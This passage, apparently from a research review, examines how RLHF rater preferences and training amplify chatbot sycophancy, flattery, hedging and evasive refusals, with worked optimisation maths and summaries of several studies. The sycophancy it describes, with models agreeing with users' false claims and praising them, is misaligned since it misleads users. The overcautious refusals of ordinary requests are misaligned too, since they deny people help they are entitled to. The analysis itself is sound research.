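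The less human answer won 40% of the time and the original 36%; the rest were ties. Excluding ties, the less human answer won 52.6% of the time, which is not significantly different from 50%. Training on preferred answers may also have improved the model in other ways. The researchers trained a second model on 500 comparisons chosen without regard to tone, which would have been a fairer baseline, but they did not use it in this test.

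The participants' comments suggest that opposite reactions to courtesy partly cancelled out. Some liked the original model for being "friendly" and "personable", while others found it "too friendly" or preferred the retrained model because it was "less wordy". One wrote, "I really don't like the AI implying that it's sorry". Raters may therefore care about tone but disagree about it, even when the average is close to zero.

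Zhao and Hawkins kept length roughly equal by studying brief feedback. In each scenario, someone asks a speaker for an opinion on a presentation, a song or another piece of work. The speaker's true opinion ranges from zero to three hearts, and the speaker wants to be informative, kind or both, or has no stated goal. People and three language models wrote replies, and the models were told to be concise. Then 156 evaluators chose between pairs of replies.

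The evaluators preferred the models' replies to the human ones 66% of the time. The models used more negative politeness than people did, even when the speaker had loved the performance, but this doesn't seem to explain the preference. The mix of politeness strategies did not differ significantly between preferred and non-preferred replies (p = 0.087). A classifier using numerical summaries of the replies' meaning distinguished preferred from non-preferred replies with only 54% accuracy, compared with 83% for distinguishing human from model replies.

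Zhao and Hawkins say they can't explain the evaluators' choices. They suggest that evaluators may have overlooked the speaker's opinion and goal and picked whichever reply sounded nicer. Yet when both replies came from a model, evaluators chose the one written for the stated goal 75% of the time, so they must have paid some attention to the scenario.

That attention could help explain why no difference appeared. Raters should prefer a kind reply when the speaker wants to be kind and a blunter one when the speaker wants to be informative. If the researchers combined these judgements, the preferred and non-preferred replies would be about equally polite, even though politeness had influenced many choices. The finding is good evidence that raters do not favour one politeness strategy in every situation, but weak evidence that they ignore politeness.

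### Topic, raters and length

These studies probably disagree partly because they cover different types of request. *Social Sycophancy* covered personal advice, where sympathy is often part of a good answer. PRISM as a whole leans towards values and controversy, and participants who chose a controversial topic gave respectful answers somewhat lower slider scores. But topic can't explain the whole disagreement, because preferred answers in the Arena data sounded less human within every topic that Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky identified, including life advice.

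Differences between raters are a less convincing explanation, at least within PRISM. Kyrychenko and colleagues found that the effects of compassion and respect were similar across age, gender and ethnicity, and Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky found no significant demographic differences in the preference for less human-sounding answers. PRISM's participants could still differ as a group from Arena's volunteers, who choose their own tasks and may visit for amusement.

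Length is harder to rule out. In an earlier analysis, Arena found that length had by far the largest effect of the style features it measured, and warned that longer answers may also have better content. Suppose raters don't care about warmth, the longer answer wins 58% of the time, and the warmer answer is longer in three quarters of pairs. The warmer answer then wins 0.75 × 58% + 0.25 × 42% = 54% of the time, and a reward model trained on those choices could learn a bonus of about 0.16 for warmth. Kyrychenko and colleagues did not hold length constant, so some of the large effect they found for reasoning and nuance may also come from longer answers.

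A two-word compliment adds almost nothing to an answer's length, but models that open with one may also write longer or more careful answers.

### The missing test of an opener

None of these studies isolates the effect of the opener. To do that, researchers would have to take a fixed answer, add or remove only "Great question!" or "I apologize", and ask people to choose between the two versions. The rewritten pairs in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* come closer, but the sample pair for sycophancy changes more than the opener. The evidence on apologies is even weaker. It consists mostly of phrase counts, comments from individual raters and refusals that lost comparisons for other reasons.

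A good test would use three versions of each answer: one with no opener, one with a compliment and one with a neutral sentence of the same length, such as "Here is some information". Comparing the last two would separate the effect of praise from that of a few extra words. If the true win rate were 52.6%, as in the *HUMT DUMT* comparison, about 1,450 independent votes would be needed to put it two standard errors above an even split. Each type of request would need that many votes, because a compliment that pleases someone asking about a breakup may irritate someone who wants a line of code.

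## What raters are told and who they are

Raters choose hedged text slightly less often than plain text, yet early tuned models became known for hedging. Scale AI (2022), a company through which OpenAI hired some of its raters, described InstructGPT as "inappropriately hedging its answers". If raters' preferences were the only influence, training should have reduced hedging.

Disclaimers are less puzzling than hedges. A hedge such as "I'm not sure" casts doubt on the answer, whereas a reminder to respect other people's privacy warns the user about what they might do with it, so raters can dislike hedges and still approve of disclaimers. The table gives kappa for three of the traits that Findeis and colleagues measured, with relevance in brackets.

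| The answer that... | MultiPref | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| includes more ethical considerations | 0.31 (27%) | −0.02 (19%) | 0.27 (48%) |
| contains less harmful information | 0.33 (6%) | −0.33 (6%) | 0.37 (12%) |
| has a more avoidant tone | −0.02 (8%) | −0.66 (11%) | −0.18 (30%) |

The answer with more ethical considerations won about 65% of the relevant pairs in MultiPref and 63% in PRISM, while Arena voters were indifferent. A reward model that matched the MultiPref rate would score that answer 0.64 higher, a much larger effect than the 0.09 to 0.18 penalty on hedges. These comparisons are confounded, partly because a paragraph on ethics also makes an answer longer. MultiPref also takes some prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, and answers to those prompts may need a warning.

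### Telling raters to reward humility

Raters' choices could therefore explain some disclaimers, but not the hedges. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the hedges came partly from their own instruction to raters to reward epistemic humility.

The instruction would not have needed to change many choices to reverse the effect of training on hedging. Suppose that raters choose the hedged answer 47% of the time without the instruction. A reward model that fits this rate exactly would score the hedged answer 0.12 lower than its rival, and training would discourage hedging. If the instruction raises the rate to 60%, the hedged answer would score 0.41 higher, and training would encourage it.

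Humility is appropriate for questions with no known answer. As with agreement, a reward model that can't distinguish these questions from others may reward hedging on all questions, and this error could add to the instruction's effect.

The same advice may also have influenced the answers that contractors wrote for InstructGPT to imitate, before anyone compared two answers.

OpenAI did much to shape its contractors' judgement. It lists written instructions, feedback on specific examples and informal conversations among the influences on their choices, along with its customers and its own usage policies. *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022), a critical study of AI, remarks that OpenAI's description of how it trained the contractors "could have been written about the language model itself".

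However, not all the instructions favoured caution. Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. A contractor labelling training data might well have rejected a hedge that left the question unanswered. The later OpenAI models that Zhou and colleagues tested used more strengtheners than hedges after RLHF, at least when asked to state their certainty, so whatever caused InstructGPT's hedging did not affect every successor in the same way.

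OpenAI also selected the contractors partly for their skill at spotting and handling sensitive prompts, and people who are good at noticing possible harm might appreciate disclaimers more than most users do. To test whether its results depended on these contractors, OpenAI asked other raters, who had produced none of the training data, to compare InstructGPT with GPT-3. They preferred InstructGPT about as often as the contractors did. Reward models trained on some contractors' choices also predicted other contractors' choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for contractors whose choices were in the training data.

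These results make it unlikely that a few unusual contractors determined what the model learned. The instructions may still have influenced it, because following the same guidelines could itself make raters agree. Raters could also have preferred InstructGPT overall while disliking its hedges, because it was much better than GPT-3 at following requests.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons

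The harmlessness comparisons in Anthropic's HH-RLHF had different instructions from the helpfulness comparisons. Crowdworkers tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful, and at each turn picked the more harmful reply. Training then treated the other reply as the better one.

A refusal is rarely the more harmful of two replies. If one reply explains how to pick a neighbour's lock and the other says "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", a worker following the instructions marks the explanation as more harmful. The refusal then becomes the chosen answer, even if the worker doesn't find it pleasant or useful. A reply that declined to help with the break-in but offered a locksmith's number would be better, but workers could favour one only if the model wrote it.

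If raters judged refusals less harmful in 90% of such pairs, a reward model that fit those judgments exactly would score refusals 2.20 higher. Arena voters reject refusals so often that a reward model fitted to their choices would score refusals about 1.95 lower. A model trained on both kinds of comparison has to infer from the prompt whether to score a refusal higher or lower. For example, someone who asks how to kill a Linux process wants help, but the wording resembles requests from the harmlessness conversations. A reward model that mistakes the question for one of those requests will reward an unwanted apology and disclaimer.

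In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported that their earlier assistant often refused controversial questions and could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation after an objectionable request. They traced this to crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. The workers chose those replies because of what they had been asked to judge, so a reward model that learned their choices correctly would still have encouraged evasion.

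### What happened when the instructions changed

In *Constitutional AI*, the researchers told crowdworkers to prefer thoughtful harmless replies to evasive ones. Under earlier instructions, raters had judged a model trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness to be far more harmless than one trained for helpfulness alone. The gap was much smaller under the new instructions. The researchers suspected that the change had lowered the harmlessness rating of the model trained for both, because it was evasive, and raised the other model's rating.

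This is the most direct evidence that instructions can change how raters judge disclaimers and refusals, but it comes from comparing two studies that differed in more than the new instruction. A cleaner test would randomly assign raters to one instruction or the other and have everyone judge the same pairs.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment, but with an AI judge instead of people. They chose values such as supportiveness and social harmony because these seemed likely to make a judge favour agreement. They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on grades from a judge instructed to either emphasise or suppress a value. After 1,000 training steps, emphasising these values produced about three percentage points more inappropriate agreement than suppressing them. Values picked at random changed the rate in both directions.

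The experiment suggests that well-meant grading instructions can change a model's habits, but it doesn't show how closely human raters would follow them. An instruction to reward empathy may have little effect on a tired crowdworker who already has firm ideas about what makes a good answer.

### Experts, non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo

MultiPref is useful for comparing raters because two experts, two non-experts and an AI judge, GPT-4-Turbo, judged each pair. Findeis and colleagues divided the human votes into four sets, each with one vote per pair. Each set combines the votes of many people, so "Expert 1" is not an individual. The table gives the strength of three traits. Strength is the net gain in pairs won, divided by the total number of pairs.

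| The answer that... | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Non-expert 1 | Non-expert 2 | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| is more verbose | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| has more structured formatting | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| uses more formal language | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.17 |

Experts rewarded all three traits somewhat less than non-experts did, and GPT-4-Turbo rewarded them most. For verbosity, these strengths imply that experts chose the longer answer in about 66% of the relevant pairs, non-experts in 69% and GPT-4-Turbo in 70%. Two sets of the same kind never differed by more than 0.02 on any trait, so the gap for verbosity is probably real. The gap for formal language is less certain because the closest expert and non-expert sets differ by only 0.01.

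Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts and the AI judge may follow simpler rules than experts do. Experts' average strength is between 84% and 88% of the non-experts' for all three traits. Such a similar reduction could occur if experts resisted style in general, but also if they gave more weight to something the traits don't measure, such as whether a proof works, or if their choices were less consistent. GPT-4-Turbo's differences from non-experts were less uniform. It rewarded verbosity about 3% more than they did but formal language 36% more, which suggests a specific preference for formality.

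The published comparison by rater type covers only the five traits that differed most. It leaves out confidence, politeness, compliments and agreement, so for each of these the highest and lowest of the five sets differ by at most about 0.06. For all human votes combined, the strengths are 0.06 for confidence, 0.14 for politeness, 0.06 for compliments and 0.00 for agreement.

A gap of 0.06 between experts and non-experts would be small for politeness but large for confidence. If the combined figure is roughly the average of the two groups, experts could reward confidence as much as non-experts do, or as little as a third as much (0.03 compared with 0.09). The same is true of compliments. This range is approximate because the combined figure isn't always close to the average. For formal language, for example, the combined figure is 0.08, lower than in any of the four human sets. Agreement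 differs in only 4% of the pairs, so its strength would be close to zero for both groups even if one of them had a clear preference.

In the smaller MultiPref run with GPT-4o-mini as annotator, both experts and non-experts rewarded confident statements. Non-experts rewarded seven of the ten strongest traits more than experts did, and their preference for verbosity was stronger, at 0.35 compared with 0.23. Expertise therefore seems to reduce the preference for length a little, but there is no good evidence that it reduces the preference for confidence, politeness or agreement.

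It is unclear whether experts would resist a confident error in their own field. The crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study missed many errors in assertive answers, and experts should miss fewer. Testing this would require pairs in which the more confident answer is wrong, because the overall strength of the preference for confidence also reflects pairs in which the confident answer is right and experts have good reason to choose it.

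### The rater's role

The same person may judge an answer differently depending on the task. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment put raters in different roles. HH-RLHF asked crowdworkers to choose the more helpful reply as if they were the user. The crowdworkers wrote their own requests, but they were doing so as a job. Arena's volunteers bring their own questions and vote for the answer they like. Community Alignment recruited people in five countries and showed them four answers at a time to study differences in values.

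These roles could explain why the more agreeable answer had a clear advantage in the first two datasets but very little in Community Alignment. A rater who has just asked for support may enjoy getting it, while one taking part in a study of values may think harder about whether the user deserves it.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues offer this as an interpretation and did not test it. The datasets also differ in how often users were right, how open users were to correction, and what they talked about. The four answers in Community Alignment often agreed with the user to the same degree, so raters had fewer chances to reveal a preference. The chosen answer was the single most agreeable of the four in only 5.3% of cases. Raters with no preference would choose such an answer at most 25% of the time, and frequent ties would push that figure much lower, so the 5.3% does not necessarily show a strong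 aversion to agreement.

The rater's role may also affect how they judge disclaimers. An Arena voter who knows why they asked about lock-picking has little use for a warning about burglary, whereas a paid rater judging a stranger's question can't rule out a bad motive. This would fit the finding that Arena voters are indifferent to ethical considerations while MultiPref raters reward them. PRISM fits less well, because its participants wrote their own prompts and still rewarded ethical considerations. However, they were often discussing controversial subjects, where ethics may be part of the answer rather than a disclaimer.

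To separate the effect of the voter's role from that of the prompts, researchers could take questions that Arena visitors had asked, have other people vote on the same answers while imagining they were the user, and compare their votes with the visitors'. If the new voters showed a weaker preference for agreement, the visitors' personal stake would be a likely cause of the difference.

Developers may also adapt a model to the people who will judge it. In April 2025, the version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that competed in Chatbot Arena differed from the one Meta released. Findeis and colleagues compared the two versions' answers to the same prompts and found that the Arena version was more complimentary in at least 92% of cases and more enthusiastic in at least 95%. Arena voters have only a mild preference for compliments, so the difference seems far greater than their votes alone would justify.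 The comparison doesn't show how Meta trained either version or whether it added the compliments to win votes.

### Raters' passing states

Instructions and roles are fixed in advance, but a rater's mood and attention can change during a shift. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that stressful working conditions may systematically change what raters reward. For example, a rater might prefer an answer that offers immediate and intense emotional validation when strained, but a more measured one when rested.

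In one version of the Bradley-Terry model, an answer's score depends on the prompt, the answer and the rater's state. The reward model isn't given that state, so it learns the average choice rate across all the states raters were in.

Suppose rested raters choose the more validating of two answers 50% of the time and strained raters choose it 65% of the time. If strained raters make 30% of the comparisons, the overall rate is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 65% = 54.5%. A reward model that fit this rate exactly would score the validating answer 0.18 higher, even though rested raters have no preference. Collecting more comparisons under the same conditions would make the estimate of this bonus more precise but would not remove the bonus.

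Averaging won't remove the effect of the strain if it pushes choices in the same direction often enough, even if each rater's state is independent of the others'. When raters share conditions, such as a week of distressing material, their choices may also become correlated. A thousand votes then contain less information than a thousand independent votes would, and checking whether raters agree with one another won't expose the problem, because they have all shifted together.

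The framework describes two ways strain could reach preference data. Workers may carry it over from labelling harmful content to comparing chatbot answers, or the comparison work itself may cause it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that most public evidence of strain among such workers concerns content moderation and safety labelling. Much less is known about people who compare answers, especially in supportive conversations.

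The paper sets out five predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but does not show that raters' states have biased any real dataset. It also proposes signs to look for in a model's answers, including how early validation appears, how strong it is and how much of the answer it takes up before any advice. Ordinary sentiment measures would miss these differences, because a calm reply and a gushing one can both count as positive. The researchers have not yet shown that their measures are reliable.

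Even with reliable measures, researchers could not trace the style to strained raters. A model might validate people's feelings at length because rested raters like it, because raters were instructed to favor empathy, or because it learned the habit before it was trained on any comparisons. Public datasets often record when a rater made each choice, and sometimes who the rater was, but not how long they had been working or what they had seen before. The most convincing test would have the same people judge similar pairs of responses when rested and after hours of distressing work.

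## How a small lean among raters grows during training

Most of the leans described so far are mild. When raters choose a flattering answer 55% of the time, an exact reward model scores it only 0.20 higher, and a gap that small decides few comparisons. Training can still turn this lean into a habit, even if the reward model makes no errors, because it pushes the language model towards whatever scores higher, however narrow the margin.

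### From a score gap to a habit

In RLHF, the developer maximises the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. If the tuned model could take any form, the best solution for each prompt would be

tuned probability = starting probability × exp(score / β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Shapira and colleagues build their analysis on this formula, but they write β for the inverse, so a large β in their paper means strong optimisation. Here, a small β does.

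Suppose the starting model flatters the user in 20% of its answers, and the flattering answers are otherwise as good as the plain ones. The odds of flattery are then 0.25, and tuning multiplies them by exp(0.20/β). If β is 1, the odds rise to 0.31, so the model flatters in about 23% of answers. If β is 0.1, the odds rise to 1.86, or about 65% of answers.

The table gives the tuned rate for other starting rates and values of β. Raters choose flattery 55% of the time throughout.

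| Starting rate | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2% | 2.7% | 7% | 36% |
| 20% | 23% | 41% | 65% | 93% |
| 50% | 55% | 73% | 88% | 98% |

The tuned rate matches the raters' own 55% only when the model starts at an even split and β is 1. Reducing β to 0.1 raises the raters' odds, 55 to 45, to the tenth power. The result also depends on how often the model used the phrase before tuning, so the same training can make a fairly common phrase dominant but may leave a rare one uncommon.

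The effect of a given β depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score is equivalent to halving β. The formula describes the end point of ideal training, and a real run may stop well short of it.

A developer can also optimise without training by using best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers from the model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. If the answers differed only in flattery, a flattering one would win whenever the sample contained one. If the model flattered in 20% of its answers, that would happen 59% of the time for N = 4 and 97% for N = 16. A 50.1% rater preference for flattery would have the same effect as a 55% preference. In practice, answers differ far more in content than in flattery, so a reward gap of 0.20 from flattery changes the winner only when the scores are otherwise close.

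### The condition for more agreement

Shapira and colleagues use the formula to work out when training makes a model agree more with users' false claims. For one prompt, let p be the share of the starting model's answers that agree, and sort the answers into agreeing and correcting ones. M₁ is the average of exp(score/β) among the agreeing answers, and M₀ is the same average among the correcting ones. Then

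change in agreement = p(1 − p)(M₁ − M₀) / Z

Agreement rises exactly when M₁ is larger than M₀. Across many prompts, the condition is that agreement and exp(score/β) have a positive covariance under the starting model, after dividing each prompt's covariance by Z and averaging over prompts. This means agreeing answers must be over-represented among high-scoring answers.

The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the starting model agrees half the time, and almost zero when it nearly always agrees or nearly always disagrees. If the model consistently gives correct answers even when the user disagrees, there is little agreement for training to amplify.

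Stronger optimisation doesn't always increase sycophancy, because the exponential gives extra weight to the highest scores, and a few outstanding answers can reverse the result. One of the proofs in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* relies on such a case. If every agreeing answer scores 1, while 90% of corrections score 0 and the other 10% are excellent and score 3, agreeing answers have the higher average, 1 against 0.3. For a model that starts at 50% agreement, a β of 2 raises agreement to 55%, but a β of 0.5, which means stronger optimisation, lowers it to 15% because the excellent corrections then carry the most weight.

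When optimisation is weak, the tails matter much less. For large β, exp(score/β) is close to 1 + score/β, and the change in agreement becomes approximately

p(1 − p) × mean gap / β

The mean gap is the average score of the agreeing answers minus that of the correcting ones. In the flattery example at β = 1, the approximation gives a rise of 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.032, which takes flattery from 20% to 23.2%. The exact value is 23.4%. At β = 0.1 the approximation gives 52% instead of 65%, so under strong optimisation it indicates the direction of the drift but not its size.

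### Which choices create the gap

The mean gap between agreeing answers and corrections comes from the reward model, which learns from raters. Only pairs with one answer of each kind can establish how the two groups rank against each other, because adding the same amount to the score of every agreeing answer would not change the difference between any two agreeing answers or any two corrections.

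Shapira and colleagues summarise the raters' choices on mixed pairs in a bias statistic:

B = average of ln(P / (1 − P))

When a rater compares an answer that agrees with the user and one that doesn't, let P be the probability that the rater chooses the agreeing answer. If raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, a reward model that matches them exactly gives the two answers rewards that differ by ln(P/(1 − P)). B is the average of this difference across all such pairs, and weak optimisation increases agreement whenever B is positive. If raters choose the agreeing answer with 55% probability in every pair, B is about 0.20.

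B can be negative even when agreeing answers win most comparisons. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine out of ten mixed pairs, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where it endorses something dangerous. The agreeing answer wins 54% of all comparisons, yet B is about −0.09 because the near-certain loss in the tenth pair outweighs the small advantage in the other nine. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that unwarranted agreement had pooled win rates of 55% in Arena and 58% in HH-RLHF, but these rates therefore don't show whether training on those datasets would increase it.

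If raters' choices don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, the guarantee is weaker. Let ε be the average error in the fitted probabilities on mixed pairs, and let all the probabilities, real and fitted, lie between δ and 1 − δ. Shapira and colleagues prove that

mean gap ≥ B − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

If the probabilities are between 10% and 90% and the average error is two percentage points, the last term is 0.22, which is more than the opener's 0.20. The theorem therefore can't guarantee that a reward model with this much error will preserve such a small lean. The paper also constructs a set of four answers for which B is 0.32 but the best-fitting reward model scores agreement 0.07 lower on average.

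Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why B might be positive. Raters may like supportive answers, or they may share the user's misconception and pick the answer that agrees with it. The second should matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. They conjecture that such data will produce more sycophantic models than data from independent raters, but they did not test this. The earlier comparison of Arena with PRISM suggests that raters judging answers to their own prompts can't be the whole explanation.

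### A penalty that cancels the drift

The analysis also leads to a correction. The developer subtracts a penalty λ from the score of any answer that agrees with a false claim:

λ = β × ln(M₁ / M₀), or zero if M₁ is not larger than M₀

In the flattery example, applying the same penalty to flattering answers gives λ = 0.20 at any β, which equals the raters' lean. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among models that agree no more than the starting model, this penalty yields the one closest to the ordinary tuned model in KL divergence. By that measure, it preserves as much as possible of what the model would otherwise learn from RLHF.

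The penalty stops agreement from increasing but doesn't reduce sycophancy already present in the starting model. It also requires a program that can detect when a user is wrong and when an answer endorses the error. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the detector would be noisy and that training might exploit its mistakes. They did not train a model with their penalty, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

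### Tests with real reward models

The theorems linking raters to rewards assume unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can represent any scores, and the formula for the tuned model assumes exact optimisation. Shapira and colleagues tested how well the results hold without these conditions, using three public reward models with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. They took their prompts from Sharma and colleagues' test set. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure."

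The experiment used 128 generated answers for each prompt, 64 written under an instruction to support the user's view and 64 under an instruction to put accuracy first. The three reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score than the corrections on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The largest model did no better than the other two.

The researchers then sampled N answers per prompt from a different language model and kept the one the reward model scored highest. As N increased, agreement rose on prompts with a positive gap and fell on those with a negative gap. Some of this shift was inevitable, because best-of-N sampling selects answers that the reward model scores highly. A more informative result was that gaps measured on one model's deliberately agreeing or correcting answers predicted how agreement changed in another model's ordinary answers. The second model was also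 more sycophantic after reinforcement learning.

These tests don't establish that raters caused the gaps. Nobody asked raters to choose between the same answers, so the gaps could equally come from reward-model error. The two instructions probably changed the style of the answers as well as their position, and the researchers note that a preference for assertive or encouraging wording could account for part of the difference. They also did not control for length. Some prompts had no false claim to correct, such as a question about the model's favourite colour with blue as the suggested answer.

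### Optimising against Claude 2's reward model

Sharma and colleagues had earlier measured how three kinds of sycophancy change when a company optimises against a reward model it uses in production. Feedback sycophancy is praising an argument more when the user claims to like it. Answer sycophancy is a change in accuracy when the user suggests an answer. Mimicry sycophancy is repeating a user's mistake, such as discussing John Donne's "Song" as a poem by Sylvia Plath.

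In the best-of-N runs, an earlier Claude model trained only for helpfulness wrote 32 answers to each prompt, and Claude 2's reward model chose the best of N of them, with N up to 32. Answer and mimicry sycophancy fell as N increased. But feedback and mimicry sycophancy rose during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. In a separate reinforcement learning run with a 52-billion-parameter model and a different reward model, feedback and answer sycophancy rose, while mimicry showed no clear trend.

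Mimicry fell under best-of-N sampling but rose under reinforcement learning, although both used the same reward model. Sharma and colleagues leave the interaction between reward model and algorithm to later work. Differences in the starting models and prompts may be enough to explain the result. It may also arise because best-of-N sampling treats each prompt separately, as Shapira and colleagues' formula does, whereas reinforcement learning changes parameters that affect every prompt. A model rewarded for accepting what users say in one setting could start doing so in another, even where the reward model would prefer a correction.

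For comparison, the researchers made a less sycophantic version of Claude 2's reward model by placing a request for truthful answers before the conversation it scored. Best-of-N sampling with the original reward model consistently gave more sycophantic answers than sampling with this version. Optimisation can therefore reduce sycophancy and still leave more of it than a better reward model would.

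A harsher test of the persuasive falsehoods again sampled 4,096 answers to each misconception from a model told to deceive, then compared how different judges picked the best answer. On the hardest misconceptions, a perfect judge, which always picks a truthful answer if the sample contains one, still picked a false answer about 25% of the time. Claude 2's reward model did so about 75% of the time. For about half of these misconceptions, the reward model picked a false answer even though the sample contained a truthful one.

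This evidence does not isolate the raters' contribution, because Claude 2's reward model learned helpfulness from human judgements but harmlessness from AI judgements, and it may also have misjudged what its human raters preferred. Sharma and colleagues draw the more limited inference that the reward model did not strongly penalise sycophancy. If it had, training should have removed the sycophancy present at the start, and it did not.

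### Agreement before preference training

In 2022, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic gave models a short biography of a user that included the user's views, then asked which of two positions the models supported. The models tended to choose the position that matched the user's views. Wei and colleagues confirmed this tendency in 2023, and both groups found that it was stronger in larger models.

Yang and colleagues have since run this test and another, SycEval, at each stage of training in three open models. SycEval measures how often a model switches from a correct answer to a wrong one when a user disputes it with up to four increasingly forceful rebuttals. The questions are mathematical or medical. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic answers. SFT is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and "Preference" is the stage in which the model trains on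 comparisons.

| Test and model | Base | SFT | Preference | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Echoing opinions: SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Echoing opinions: OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Echoing opinions: Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Giving in to rebuttals: SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Giving in to rebuttals: OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
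| Giving in to rebuttals: Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |

The base models already agreed with the user in more than 70% of answers, compared with the 50% expected if the biography had no effect. Some of this may be ordinary prediction, since a document that opens with a conservative's biography is likely to continue with conservative opinions. Fine-tuning then raised the rate by 8 to 20 percentage points. In the rebuttal test, however, fine-tuning made the models slower to give in.

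The preference stage raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. These comparisons include the social sycophancy results described earlier. For OLMo 3, the largest increase in echoing after fine-tuning came later, during reinforcement learning. The rewards in that stage came from programs that check answers and, for general chat prompts, from a language model that scored the answers' quality. The stage did not train on raters' comparisons.

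To look for sycophancy in the training data, Yang and colleagues also identified a direction in each model's internal activity that corresponds to agreeing with the user, then measured how strongly each dataset activated it. In every model, the four datasets that activated it most were from the fine-tuning stage. This suggests that the habit comes from fine-tuning data but doesn't prove it, because they did not retrain the models without those datasets. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites related work in which directions found during pretraining could still steer the finished model.

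Yang and colleagues conclude that human preferences may matter less than developers' choices of training data. But at least two of the three models are a poor test of human preferences. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the preference data for that model's chat version combined pairs chosen by a heuristic with pairs judged by a GPT model. A GPT model also judged Tülu 3's pairs. A small change during these models' preference stage is therefore weak evidence of how much a lean among human raters would grow.

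### More agreement without a lean towards it

Another test found a much larger effect of preference training in OLMo 3. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that the models answered correctly at first, then challenged each answer with remarks such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". OLMo 3 switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after fine-tuning and 32% after DPO. Later reinforcement learning hardly changed the rate.

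The odds of giving in rose about 3.4-fold, compared with 1.15-fold in Yang and colleagues' rebuttal test at the same two stages. Different questions and stronger rebuttals may explain some of the gap. Either way, a single score isn't enough to establish how much a training stage contributes to sycophancy.

Under the formula for the optimum, a score gap of only 0.12 at β = 0.1 would raise the odds that much. Yet the preference data contained no visible lean towards agreement. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and the user made a factual correction in just 11. Among these, Blank and colleagues found none where the chosen answer gave in to a user who was wrong.

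The effect came mainly from the models that wrote the answers. In half of the main data, Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. The larger model gave in to challenges 22.5 times as often. DPO raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones, so it reinforces whatever distinguishes the larger model's writing, apparently including its readiness to agree.

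Blank and colleagues tested this by swapping the labels. The tuned model gave in 35% of the time when the large model's answers were the chosen ones, and 0.6% of the time when the small model's were. Across 15 training runs with different pairs of models, the log ratio of the two models' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the tuned model's rate. Fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone increased sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did, so the contrast with the rejected answers mattered.

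Human raters could have a similar effect. If they prefer a strong model's answers for their content, and strong models also agree or compliment more, training could increase both habits even if raters don't care about either. Whether the effect would be as large is unknown, because no human made the choices in these experiments. Tülu 3, whose data came from a wider mix of models, became slightly less sycophantic during DPO. When Blank and colleagues replaced the answers in that data with ones from the two Qwen models, its rate of sycophancy more than doubled.

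### Counting the phrases

These studies all score behaviour. Far fewer count openers, apologies and disclaimers at successive stages of training, and the best available evidence on those phrases is indirect. Zhou and colleagues compared base and RLHF models only on hedges and strengtheners, and Hosking and colleagues' result for Llama 2 concerned rated assertiveness.

The closest study of vocabulary is *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), which identified words that language models probably use more because of learning from human feedback. It then asked people to choose between versions of a text with more or fewer of these words. People chose the version with more of them in 52.4% of about 4,000 choices.

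The theory depends on a lean of this kind, though this one is very mild. A reward model that captured it exactly would score the wordier variant about 0.10 higher. If 20% of a model's texts were initially in that style, tuning at β = 0.1 would raise the share to about 40%, all else equal. The study measured the lean but not this growth, so the calculation shows only that a preference too weak for most raters to notice could produce obvious overuse.

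The lean may also fade once people recognise a word as typical of AI. People chose the variant with more of the favoured words only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. The researchers suggest that the word stood out. If so, raters might begin to reject a phrase that earlier rounds of training had made too common. Their rejections would correct the model only if the developer kept collecting new comparisons instead of training against a fixed reward model.

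### The GPT-4o update

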